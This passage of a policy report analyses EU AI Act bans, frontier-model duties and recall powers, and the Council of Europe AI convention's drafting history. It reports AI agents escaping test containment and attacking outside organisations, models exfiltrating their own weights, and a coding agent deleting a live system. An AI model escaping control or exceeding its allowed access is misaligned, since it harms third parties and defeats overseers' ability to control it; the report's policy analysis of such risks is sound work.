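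The rules on penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the powers to enforce the bans came later. In its guidelines, the Commission had expected both to start together. In its 2026 review of the list, it gave 2 August 2026 as the date for enforcement and said member states were still designating authorities. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the chapter on penalties has an early starting date, while the provisions on market surveillance follow the Act's general one. For a year, then, the law provided for very large fines without a complete system for investigating violations. People harmed by a banned practice could still ask a national court for an injunction.

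No authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5 by early 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Because the enforcement system was still incomplete, this is poor evidence of whether companies and police forces were obeying the bans.

The bans can apply to companies based outside the EU. The Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it is based, and also foreign providers and users if the system's output is used in the EU. If a German employer sent recordings of staff meetings to an American contractor and received reports on each employee's mood, both could be liable, even though the software ran only in the United States.

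The Act does not stop European companies from selling banned systems abroad, provided that nobody uses the results in the EU. Parliament tried and failed to prohibit such exports. García Majado writes that the French company Idemia had earlier sold facial recognition to Shanghai's public security bureau, and that the Dutch company Noldus had sold software that analyses facial expressions to China's public security ministry.

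### Whether the exceptions hollow out the bans

AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, calls several of the bans partial. It objects that police may search recorded footage on suspicion of any crime, that exports remain legal, and that governments secured a national security exemption. García Majado adds that a ban fails if a single condition is missing or impossible to prove, and that some conditions concern intentions or likely future harm, which are hard to prove.

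García Majado also finds the limits inconsistent. Lawmakers justified the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education by citing the technology's unreliability and the imbalance of power between the people involved. Both reasons apply at least as strongly when a border guard questions an asylum seeker, yet the technology remains legal there. The Commission's approach to interpretation does not correct this inconsistency, since it wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, given the high fines.

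Defenders of the Act can reply that a practice outside Article 5 may still be regulated. Most systems that benefit from an exception count as high-risk and must meet the Act's requirements for that tier. Data protection and anti-discrimination law also continue to apply, as the Mercadona case showed. García Majado accepts that banning more uses does not necessarily protect people better, because AI can also help them exercise their rights or keep them safe. Lawmakers concluded that finding a kidnapped child or stopping a terrorist could outweigh the intrusion of live facial recognition if a court or independent authority checked each case.

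The reply is convincing for some of the exceptions, such as medical uses of emotion recognition. It is weaker for policing, because the main requirements for high-risk systems of this kind will not apply until 2 December 2027. It fails for systems used only for national security, because neither the bans nor the high-risk rules apply to them. However, AlgorithmWatch argues that governments must justify that exemption case by case under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

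Live facial recognition shows how far the EU's bans can be from a strict red line. Parliament and the Council exempted the three purposes that governments most wanted to keep. For these, a court or independent authority weighs necessity against intrusion, which is a way of managing risk. For any other purpose the ban is a real limit that applies whatever the benefit, so police may not use the technology to find burglars, however many it would catch.

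### The first review of the list

The Commission must consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing, a duty that Parliament added to the Act. It can amend the list of high-risk uses itself, but to change the bans it has to propose a new law. The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared on 20 May 2026. Officials looked for practices that undermined EU values or fundamental rights, fell outside the existing bans and were not adequately covered by other EU law.

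Most member states at a consultation meeting in May 2025 saw no need for changes, largely because they had little experience of the bans. A public consultation that summer drew 547 responses, of which just over a tenth proposed new prohibitions. The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitoring database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. About a fifth either fell under Article 5 or were serious enough to compare with the practices it bans.

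The Commission found one potential gap in the bans. AI systems were generating child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover this, because the systems were not manipulating the victims into harmful behaviour. Legislators closed the gap in July 2026 with the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), whose new bans took effect on 2 December.

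The Commission went no further than monitoring on other proposals. It said it lacked evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people from emotion recognition in migration, but those rules had not begun to apply, so such evidence was unlikely to exist. It took a similar position on addictive design, and thought the existing bans might already cover AI-assisted scams that caused significant financial harm.

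The review did not discuss whether to ban any behaviour of frontier models, such as copying themselves or escaping human control. One member state made the nearest proposal, a ban on AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought that other EU laws covered the risk well enough, but agreed to keep watching it. The Commission's method also made a frontier ban unlikely, because officials set aside hypothetical incidents and studied those in which harm had occurred or was reasonably likely. They would probably have excluded a case in which a model copied itself in a laboratory without hurting anyone.

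## Why the AI Act does not ban frontier model behaviours

The AI Act deals with frontier models in a separate part, Chapter V, which places duties on their developers but contains no prohibitions. A company may sell a model that can copy itself or deceive its testers, as long as it has assessed and reduced the risks. If the European Commission decides that the company has not done enough, it can have the model taken off the market as a last resort.

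### How a model comes under the stricter rules

Chapter V of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Stricter rules apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale.

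*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, sets out two ways a model can enter this category. The model may have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, or the Commission may designate it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The designation criteria, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13*, include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the size and quality of the training data.

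Capabilities are hard to measure directly, so the Act also uses a numerical shortcut. It presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a model of the usual design takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data:

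training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations (6 × 4.05 × 10^11 parameters × 1.56 × 10^13 tokens), nearly four times the threshold of 10^25. The version with 70 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, stays below the threshold at 6.3 × 10^24. An Nvidia H100 chip, which in practice performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would take almost 800 years to reach the threshold, while ten thousand of them would take 29 days.

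Compute is a crude measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer with better methods can train a more capable model with less compute, and the Commission's power to designate models is meant to cover such cases. A provider whose model meets the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026.

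A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act expects companies to know this before training ends, because such large projects take considerable planning. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission wrote that only a handful of companies were developing models in this category.

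### What the developer must do

Article 55 gives these companies four further duties:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks arising from its development, release or use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces Chapter V.
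- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

Under the AI Act, a developer whose new model copies itself during testing must document the result, estimate how likely the behaviour is in real use and what harm it could do, and reduce the risk. The developer may then release the model, as it could under the Seoul commitments, but the Act lets a public authority demand the evidence and impose a fine.

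The duties took effect in August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy, three of the EU's largest countries, tried to keep binding duties of this kind out of the Act. The European Parliament had voted that June to require developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for large models that others can adapt to many tasks, to identify and reduce risks before release. Spain, which then chaired the Council, was working on a compromise with stricter rules for the most powerful models. In November, weeks before the negotiators hoped to finish, the three governments circulated a joint paper opposing the compromise.

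France, Germany and Italy argued mainly that the danger came from how people applied AI. They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", in a passage that TechInformed quotes from a Reuters report. They also opposed "un-tested norms". Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* adds that they wanted the law to focus on general-purpose systems and their uses.

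They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of statutory duties. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) describes this as an interim arrangement. Developers would publish data sheets describing each model, its intended uses and the results of studies on bias, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Companies would at first face no penalties for breaking a code, according to a Euractiv report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced in *EU* (2023).

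The governments also had industrial reasons. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies building foundation models, and both were lobbying against strict rules for these models. AI experts protested in a letter to the German government on 28 November.

In the deal of December 2023, Parliament secured binding duties, backed by fines, for every provider of a general-purpose model, and heavier duties for the top tier. The three governments got a code of practice as the main way for companies to show that they comply, lighter rules for most open-source models, and a compute threshold for the top tier that nearly all European developers fell below at the time.

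### Four explanations for the missing bans

The Act does not ban frontier model behaviours largely because it grew out of product-safety law. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified systems by intended purpose, so a model with no single purpose did not fit its list of bans. The Act's scope follows the same logic and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes.

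Product law can ban dangerous properties, however. EU chemicals law bans asbestos in products almost regardless of their use. Legislators had also already departed from the AI Act's original design in Chapter V, whose duties apply to a model whatever its use, so they could have added a forbidden behaviour.

Legislators may have held back because dangerous capabilities are hard to define and measure. Article 51 offers some support for this, since it uses a count of arithmetic operations as a proxy for capability and lets the Commission add benchmarks later. A legislator in 2023 would have struggled to set a legal limit on a model's skill at deception. But a ban on models copying themselves without permission would not require measuring skill, and the same legislators banned manipulation that causes "significant harm" even though that term is vague. In their paper, the three governments came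 closest to raising measurement when they mentioned "un-tested norms", but they used that phrase against statutory rules in general.

Fear of harming European developers is a better-documented explanation, but it explains why France, Germany and Italy resisted duties on developers, not why the Act lacks a ban on model behaviours. Parliament's version, the most demanding one under negotiation, contained no such ban for them to remove. A rule against releasing self-copying models would also have been a small burden for Mistral or Aleph Alpha in 2023, far smaller than the testing and documentation they were lobbying against.

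The late addition of general-purpose models to the AI Act can only partly explain why it does not ban model behaviours. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for these models. The Council added provisional wording in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Parliament followed in June 2023, and negotiators settled the two tiers in the final weeks. This left little time to draft new prohibitions, but Parliament still won four new use bans in the same negotiations. Legislators also added no behaviour limit in 2026, when they reopened the list of bans for the AI Omnibus.

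The record best supports the first explanation, with the late arrival of general-purpose models as a contributing cause. The bans concerned uses from the first draft onward, and by the time frontier models entered the negotiations, the argument was about whether their developers should have any binding duties at all. None of the three institutions proposed a limit on model behaviour in its negotiating text. Industrial interests help explain why the duties are so flexible, and the difficulty of measurement helps explain why the threshold is based on computation.

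### How close the law comes to a behaviour limit

Legislators knew about the behaviours that worry supporters of red lines. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists systemic risks that developers should consider, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty of its own, so recital 110 does not ban these behaviours.

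The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Independent experts drafted it as a detailed guide to the duties in Chapter V of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the Code's safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign still have the legal duties and must show in another way that they meet them.

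The safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The signatory first defines tiers of risk, mainly by capability. It then tests the model, compares the results with those tiers while leaving a safety margin, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may develop the model further, release it or use it only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess the risk again.

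This is the closest EU rules come to limiting what a frontier model may do, and it can apply before release. But the developer defines "acceptable", chooses the tiers, explains how it will judge them and makes the judgement. The AI Office receives the company's framework and a report on each model, and can challenge the reasoning, but the Code sets no level of self-replication or deception that is unacceptable for every developer. Two companies with nearly identical models could reach opposite conclusions, and each might satisfy the Code. The rule therefore fails the first question of the yardstick, because each company decides which outcomes are forbidden.

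Under the Code, a developer must send the AI Office a first report within five days if a serious cybersecurity breach involves a model. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems, so the Code requires developers to report this behaviour but does not ban it.

### The power to recall a model

The Commission has the final say on whether a model stays on the market. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If these are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets them request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Britain's institute needed a company's permission for comparable tests.

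*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a model's provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

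A company that refuses such a request faces a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

Article 93 gives the Commission considerable freedom. A request for mitigation depends on the results of an evaluation, but a recall only has to meet the general condition of being "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore remove a model for copying itself without permission, even though no article forbids this, or leave it on sale after the developer added monitoring. This freedom lets the Commission respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but developers cannot know in advance what would lead to a recall, and other governments have no fixed limit to copy.

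The AI Omnibus did not change these provisions. The Commission's online text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks the passages the Omnibus changed, and it marks none in Article 51 or Article 93.

### What the Commission has done since 2 August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, just after two serious incidents. An OpenAI agent (a system that acts on its own to reach a goal) had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

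The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents (*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

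In October the AI Office took up the escapes of the two companies' models. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but officials found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which recounts Euronews' reporting. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on the incidents on 9 October and contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the Commission asked about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

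Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. The Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall under Chapter V. Because of this delay, nobody yet knows what it regards as an unacceptable model, but four months is a short time for a new regulator and does not show that its powers are too weak.

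A dispute over the Act's research exemption may limit the cases. Both escapes happened during tests, and lawyers told reporters in October that the exemption put them outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives that view some support, because the risks it covers include those arising from a model's development. But an exemption for pre-market research would mean little if the AI Office could always treat a laboratory accident as a failure of risk assessment. The outcome may also depend on whether the model involved was already on sale in another form.

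The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as planned testing of a system for its intended purpose, which probably would not cover an agent breaking into another company's servers.

### Whether to add explicit bans

Supporters of behaviour limits in the Act can repeat Sunak's objection to companies marking their own homework, since each developer decides what is acceptable. In a letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other campaign groups complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. A ban on releasing a model that copies itself without authorisation would replace each developer's judgement with one rule.

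It could also carry a heavier penalty, because the maximum fine for breaking a use ban is more than twice the maximum under Chapter V. An employer that uses AI to read its staff's emotions currently risks a larger percentage fine than a developer that neglects the risk of losing control of a frontier model.

The spread of agents strengthens the case for some change. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act was written before agents came into wide use and faces significant obstacles in governing them. *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) gives the example of Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud service. Such accidents show that agents can do unintended damage, but not that a ban would have prevented it. Kiro had legitimate access to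 the system, and it would be unreasonable to ban deletion in general.

The main difficulty in drafting a behaviour limit is that permitted and prohibited acts can involve much the same technical steps. For example, an agent installing a second copy of an openly published model on a new server at a customer's request does much the same things as one that is escaping. A ban would therefore have to depend on authorisation, and legislators would need to say whose permission counts and how a developer could show in advance that its model would never act without it. A ban on the ability to self-copy would be easier to test for, but might outlaw any model good enough at ordinary programming. The European Commission has called its regulatory thinking on agents "only preliminary".

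Opponents of new bans can also argue that existing powers already cover the danger. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said so in October 2026, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Even the campaigners' letter focused on using those powers fully, up to fines and removal from the market, and on building the capacity to check companies' declarations. That capacity is limited. Before the enforcement powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The same people would have to detect breaches of a new ban.

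The case for a ban is strongest for a narrow rule, such as one against a model copying its weights outside its developer's systems without authorisation. The Commission's freedom to judge each case is more useful for broad terms such as "deception" or "loss of control". But even a well-drafted new ban would not settle the dispute over the 2026 escapes, because the research exemption applies to the Act's bans too. Legislators would also have to change the Act's scope to cover a model that escapes before anyone has put it on the market.

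## The Council of Europe convention: bans left to each state

While the EU's institutions were bargaining over the AI Act, European and British officials were negotiating a treaty on AI at the Council of Europe. An early draft would have required every country that joined to ban social scoring. The treaty that the EU and Britain signed in September 2024 requires them only to consider whether they need any bans.

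The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU, although all 27 EU countries are members. It cannot pass laws, but its members draft treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the talks on the AI convention as observers.

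### What governments take on

The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention places duties on states and on the EU, which can join in its own right. A government can breach the treaty by failing to deal with what a company does, although the company itself cannot.

Each party to the convention must keep AI consistent with its human rights obligations and try to stop people from using it to undermine democratic institutions, such as independent courts. The convention also sets out seven principles, on subjects including privacy, equality and the reliability of AI systems. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision. Parties must also have a system for identifying, preventing and reducing the risks of AI.

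Most of these duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that a government can therefore rely on laws it already has, or on guidance and other administrative steps. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it is the best guide to what the drafters meant. They wanted governments to apply existing human rights and human rights obligations to AI, and did not intend to create new ones.

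### A duty to assess, a freedom to ban

The convention mentions bans on AI only in Article 16(4), under which each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban", or for other appropriate measures, on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law. A moratorium is a temporary ban that lasts until stated conditions are met.

The convention makes only the assessment compulsory. The explanatory report leaves each party to decide which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, and whether to respond with a ban, a moratorium or a milder measure. Even the duty to assess depends on the government's own opinion, so a government that never considered any use incompatible with human rights could argue that it had nothing to assess.

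A state that concludes that a use of AI violates human rights need only consider banning it, but other articles require it to act. Article 4 requires measures to keep AI consistent with human rights obligations, and Article 16(3) requires parties to seek to address AI's harmful effects adequately. The state could respond with a licensing scheme or a new right of appeal instead of a ban.

The explanatory report also makes bans a last resort. Governments should consider them only for an unacceptable risk, and may first look for ways to reduce that risk. They should set up a review procedure so that they can lift a ban once the danger has fallen or a suitable safeguard exists. They may also consider the expected benefits to society when they assess risks. A ban on these terms would manage risk, but would not meet the yardstick's requirement of a limit that holds whatever the benefit. A party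 may still adopt an absolute ban, because Article 22 lets it give people more protection than the treaty requires.

The Framework Convention binds the states that ratify it, but it does not name any forbidden uses. This is the opposite weakness to that of the UNESCO Recommendation, which rejects social scoring but is not binding.

### How the list of bans disappeared

The first draft did name forbidden uses. In June 2022 the chair of the negotiating committee circulated the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted document. Its Article 14 stated that parties "shall" ban three kinds of practice:

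- public authorities' use of AI with biometric data to identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions;
- social scoring that determines access to essential services, if it leads to worse treatment in an unrelated setting or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate;
- any other use by public authorities for purposes that are incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, pursue no legitimate aim and are unnecessary in a democratic society.

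The wording on social scoring closely followed the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, except that it also covered private companies and concerned only essential services. The biometric ban went much further than anything the Commission had proposed. It had no exceptions and, read literally, would have stopped detectives from using AI to match a fingerprint from a murder scene.

Article 13 of the same draft would have required every party's domestic law to allow a ban or moratorium on AI systems that posed an unacceptable risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A separate article required efficient procedures for imposing these measures on the design and development of a system as well as its application. This left some room for behaviour limits, because a regulator could have stopped work on a dangerous system before anyone used it. But the draft judged risk by a system's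 "concrete applications", so it is unclear whether these provisions would have applied to a model that copied itself in a laboratory.

The list was gone by January 2023. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would only have required each party to "provide for the possibility" of a moratorium or ban on certain applications, where its own authorities thought one appropriate and necessary. No state would have had to ban anything, but each would have needed the legal means to do so.

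In July the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required parties to set up mechanisms for a moratorium or ban "or other appropriate measures". The last four words were an important concession, because a state could now argue that a mechanism without any power to ban was enough. The chair had written this version with the organisation's secretariat, and the committee had not yet discussed it. The wording remained in the December draft (Council of Europe, 2023), but the whole article was in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed.

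According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the committee finalised the treaty in March 2024, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May. The adopted text replaced the duty to create mechanisms with a duty to assess the need for a ban.

That last change made compliance much easier for a country like Britain. Under the January 2023 wording, ministers would have had to show that some British authority could ban an application of AI. Under the final wording, they could write an assessment and conclude that no ban was necessary. More survived of the 2022 draft's restrictions on bans than of the bans themselves. The explanatory report keeps, as recommendations, the draft's requirement to look for other safeguards first and its procedure for lifting a ban.

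### What each side wanted

The drafts show when the wording changed but not which governments asked for the changes. The chair and the secretariat prepared the January 2023 text that dropped the list. The December draft prints rival versions of several articles without naming their supporters. The drafts therefore do not prove that Britain, the United States or the Commission weakened Article 16(4).

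The Council of the EU authorised the Commission to negotiate in November 2022, five months after the convention's first draft and while the AI Act was still unfinished. The Commission had reason to oppose the draft's biometric ban, since its own proposal for the Act allowed police to use live facial recognition in certain cases and many member states wanted to keep that freedom. A stricter treaty would have forced the EU to rewrite the Act before adopting it. This motive is inferred from the draft convention and the proposed Act, not from a recorded negotiating position.

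The three parties' positions on private companies are known mainly from press reports on the closed talks. The United States reportedly wanted the treaty to apply to public authorities and let each state decide whether to cover companies. The Commission reportedly wanted companies covered as well, and some accounts placed Britain closer to the American position.

The December 2023 draft is consistent with such a dispute. One option applied the treaty to all AI activities that could interfere with human rights. Another applied it fully to public authorities but asked states only to take "appropriate steps" regarding companies. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, also attributes the treaty's handling of public and private bodies to the circumstances of its negotiation.

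None of this reporting shows who wanted weaker language on bans. The final wording suits Britain's regulator-led approach, under which ministers had declined to rule out particular uses in advance, but it would have suited any government without a list of bans.

### Companies, national security and defence

The negotiators compromised on how the treaty applies to companies. A party must apply it to its public authorities and to any company acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a welfare system. It must also "address" the risks from all other companies, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

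For the second option, the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures and does not necessarily call for new legislation. A government could therefore rely partly on promises like those companies made at Seoul, provided it still dealt with the risks and respected its other human rights obligations. The drafters expected governments that chose this option to develop their approach over time, but set no deadline.

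The exemption for national security is broader. A party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities that protect its national security interests, whether by a spy agency or a private contractor. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty still covers ordinary policing, and it covers systems built for both policing and national security when they are used for something other than national security. For example, it could cover a face-matching tool when detectives use it to look for a thief, but not when an intelligence service uses it to track a foreign agent.

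The convention excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which has kept defence out of the organisation's work since 1949. Governments therefore had to discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere.

The treaty also excludes research on systems not yet made available, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception might cover an experimental agent that broke out of a test and read strangers' private files. Even then, Article 16(4) would not require a government to consider a general ban on models that escape, because it is about uses of AI. The treaty's most relevant duty for frontier research is the more modest one in Article 25, which requires parties to share useful information, as appropriate, about risks that have arisen in research.

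### Complying on social scoring, with and without a ban

Suppose a city's housing office uses AI to rate people on its waiting list. Over several years it collects records of library fines, neighbours' complaints and social media posts, and it moves people with low ratings down the list. The treaty applies in full because the office is a public authority and the ratings don't concern national security.

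In an EU country, Article 5 of the AI Act would probably make the scheme illegal, because people would lose access to housing over conduct in unrelated settings. To show compliance with Article 16(4), the EU could report that it considered such scoring incompatible with human rights, assessed the need for a ban and adopted one. The Commission's annual review of the list would serve as the review procedure that the explanatory report recommends.

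Britain could reach the same view of social scoring, and disagreeing would be awkward because it has endorsed UNESCO's position. Ministers would then have to assess whether a ban was necessary. They might decide that data protection law, the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act already gave regulators and courts enough power, and publish guidance for housing offices. The treaty allows a party to "maintain" existing measures, so Britain would have complied without banning anything.

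In the EU, the housing office could not defend the scheme by showing that it reduced rent arrears. In Britain, an applicant on the waiting list would have to argue that the office had discriminated unlawfully, misused personal data or interfered disproportionately with private life. The office could reply that the scheme served a legitimate purpose and was proportionate. It might well lose in court over a scheme this crude, but a more careful version could be lawful in Britain and still illegal in the EU.

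Britain would break the treaty if it judged social scoring incompatible with human rights and then never considered a ban. It could also be in breach if applicants could not find out enough to challenge their ratings. Britain would have still more freedom if a private landlord ran the same scheme, because the treaty lets it choose "other appropriate measures" for companies, whereas the EU's ban covers them too.

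The treaty has only weak means of dealing with a government that made a poor assessment. Each party must set up independent oversight at home and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations. If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, they must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. The early drafts had mentioned binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice, but only if the disputing parties agreed.

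### Signed in Vilnius, slow to take effect

The Commission proposed in June 2024 that the EU sign the treaty, as EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)264* (2024) records. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on 5 September 2024, the first day it was open for signature, along with Israel, Norway and several smaller European states. Signing shows an intention to join, but the treaty binds a signatory only after that signatory ratifies it and it takes effect.

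The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), dated 3 June 2025, began the process of concluding (the EU's equivalent of ratifying) the treaty. The Commission based its case on the AI Act, which it said fully harmonises the EU's rules in this field. Under the draft decision, set out in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), the EU would carry out the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The EU would then meet the duty to assess bans through Article 5 of the AI Act, so joining would not require it to ban anything new.

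EU countries would also apply EU rules rather than the treaty in their dealings with one another. The treaty would matter more in their dealings with parties outside the EU, such as Britain if it ratified.

The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It was not yet in force when the Commission made its proposal in June 2025. Ratification by the EU would count towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. Even once the treaty is in force, it would bind Britain only if Britain ratified it.

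In the House of Lords on 23 June 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked when that would happen. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that he also asked how ministers would carry out the treaty, given their earlier statement that on ratification "existing laws and measures will be enhanced". He wanted Britain to champion binding international obligations because he thought voluntary commitments had failed to hold governments or developers to account.

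Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister in the technology department, gave no date. She replied that the convention "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations". She added that governments had broad discretion over how to implement it and could do so through sector-by-sector regulation, as Britain did.

Her description was accurate but incomplete. The explanatory report says the treaty adds no new human rights obligations, but the same passage refers to the "various legally binding obligations" that the treaty creates to make existing rights effective. Ratification would require Britain to assess possible bans, report to the other parties and maintain independent oversight. The minister did not mention these duties or explain which laws the government had once expected to enhance.

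### Whether flexibility was worth the price

ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) publicises a joint statement, made during the talks, in which civil society groups opposed blanket exemptions for defence and national security. The final convention has a blanket exemption for defence. Its national security exemption is conditional on governments respecting international law, which already bound them.

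The same objection applies to Article 16(4). The treaty leaves each state to judge whether its own practices are incompatible with human rights, and the states with the least respect for those rights are the least likely to find that they are. The article is therefore unnecessary for governments that already want to ban social scoring and avoidable for those that want to practise it.

Defenders of the treaty answer that a stricter text would have attracted fewer countries. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the choice of methods for regulating companies as a necessary response to differences between legal systems. The argument is plausible for bans too. The United States had no general federal AI law in 2024, and the EU would have struggled to accept the biometric ban in the first draft. A duty to assess also has some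 value for campaigners and opposition politicians, who can ask a minister to publish the assessment and defend its conclusions.

But this defence depends on governments ratifying the treaty. The minister said it fits Britain's existing approach and creates no new human rights obligations, yet Britain had not ratified it nearly two years after signing. The treaty's flexibility helped to win Britain's signature but had not made ratification a priority.

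The treaty leaves a way to add red lines later. Its preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so willing states could negotiate a separate protocol listing banned uses. Amending the treaty itself would be much harder, because every party would have to accept the change.

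## The competitiveness turn in Brussels, September 2024 to mid-2026

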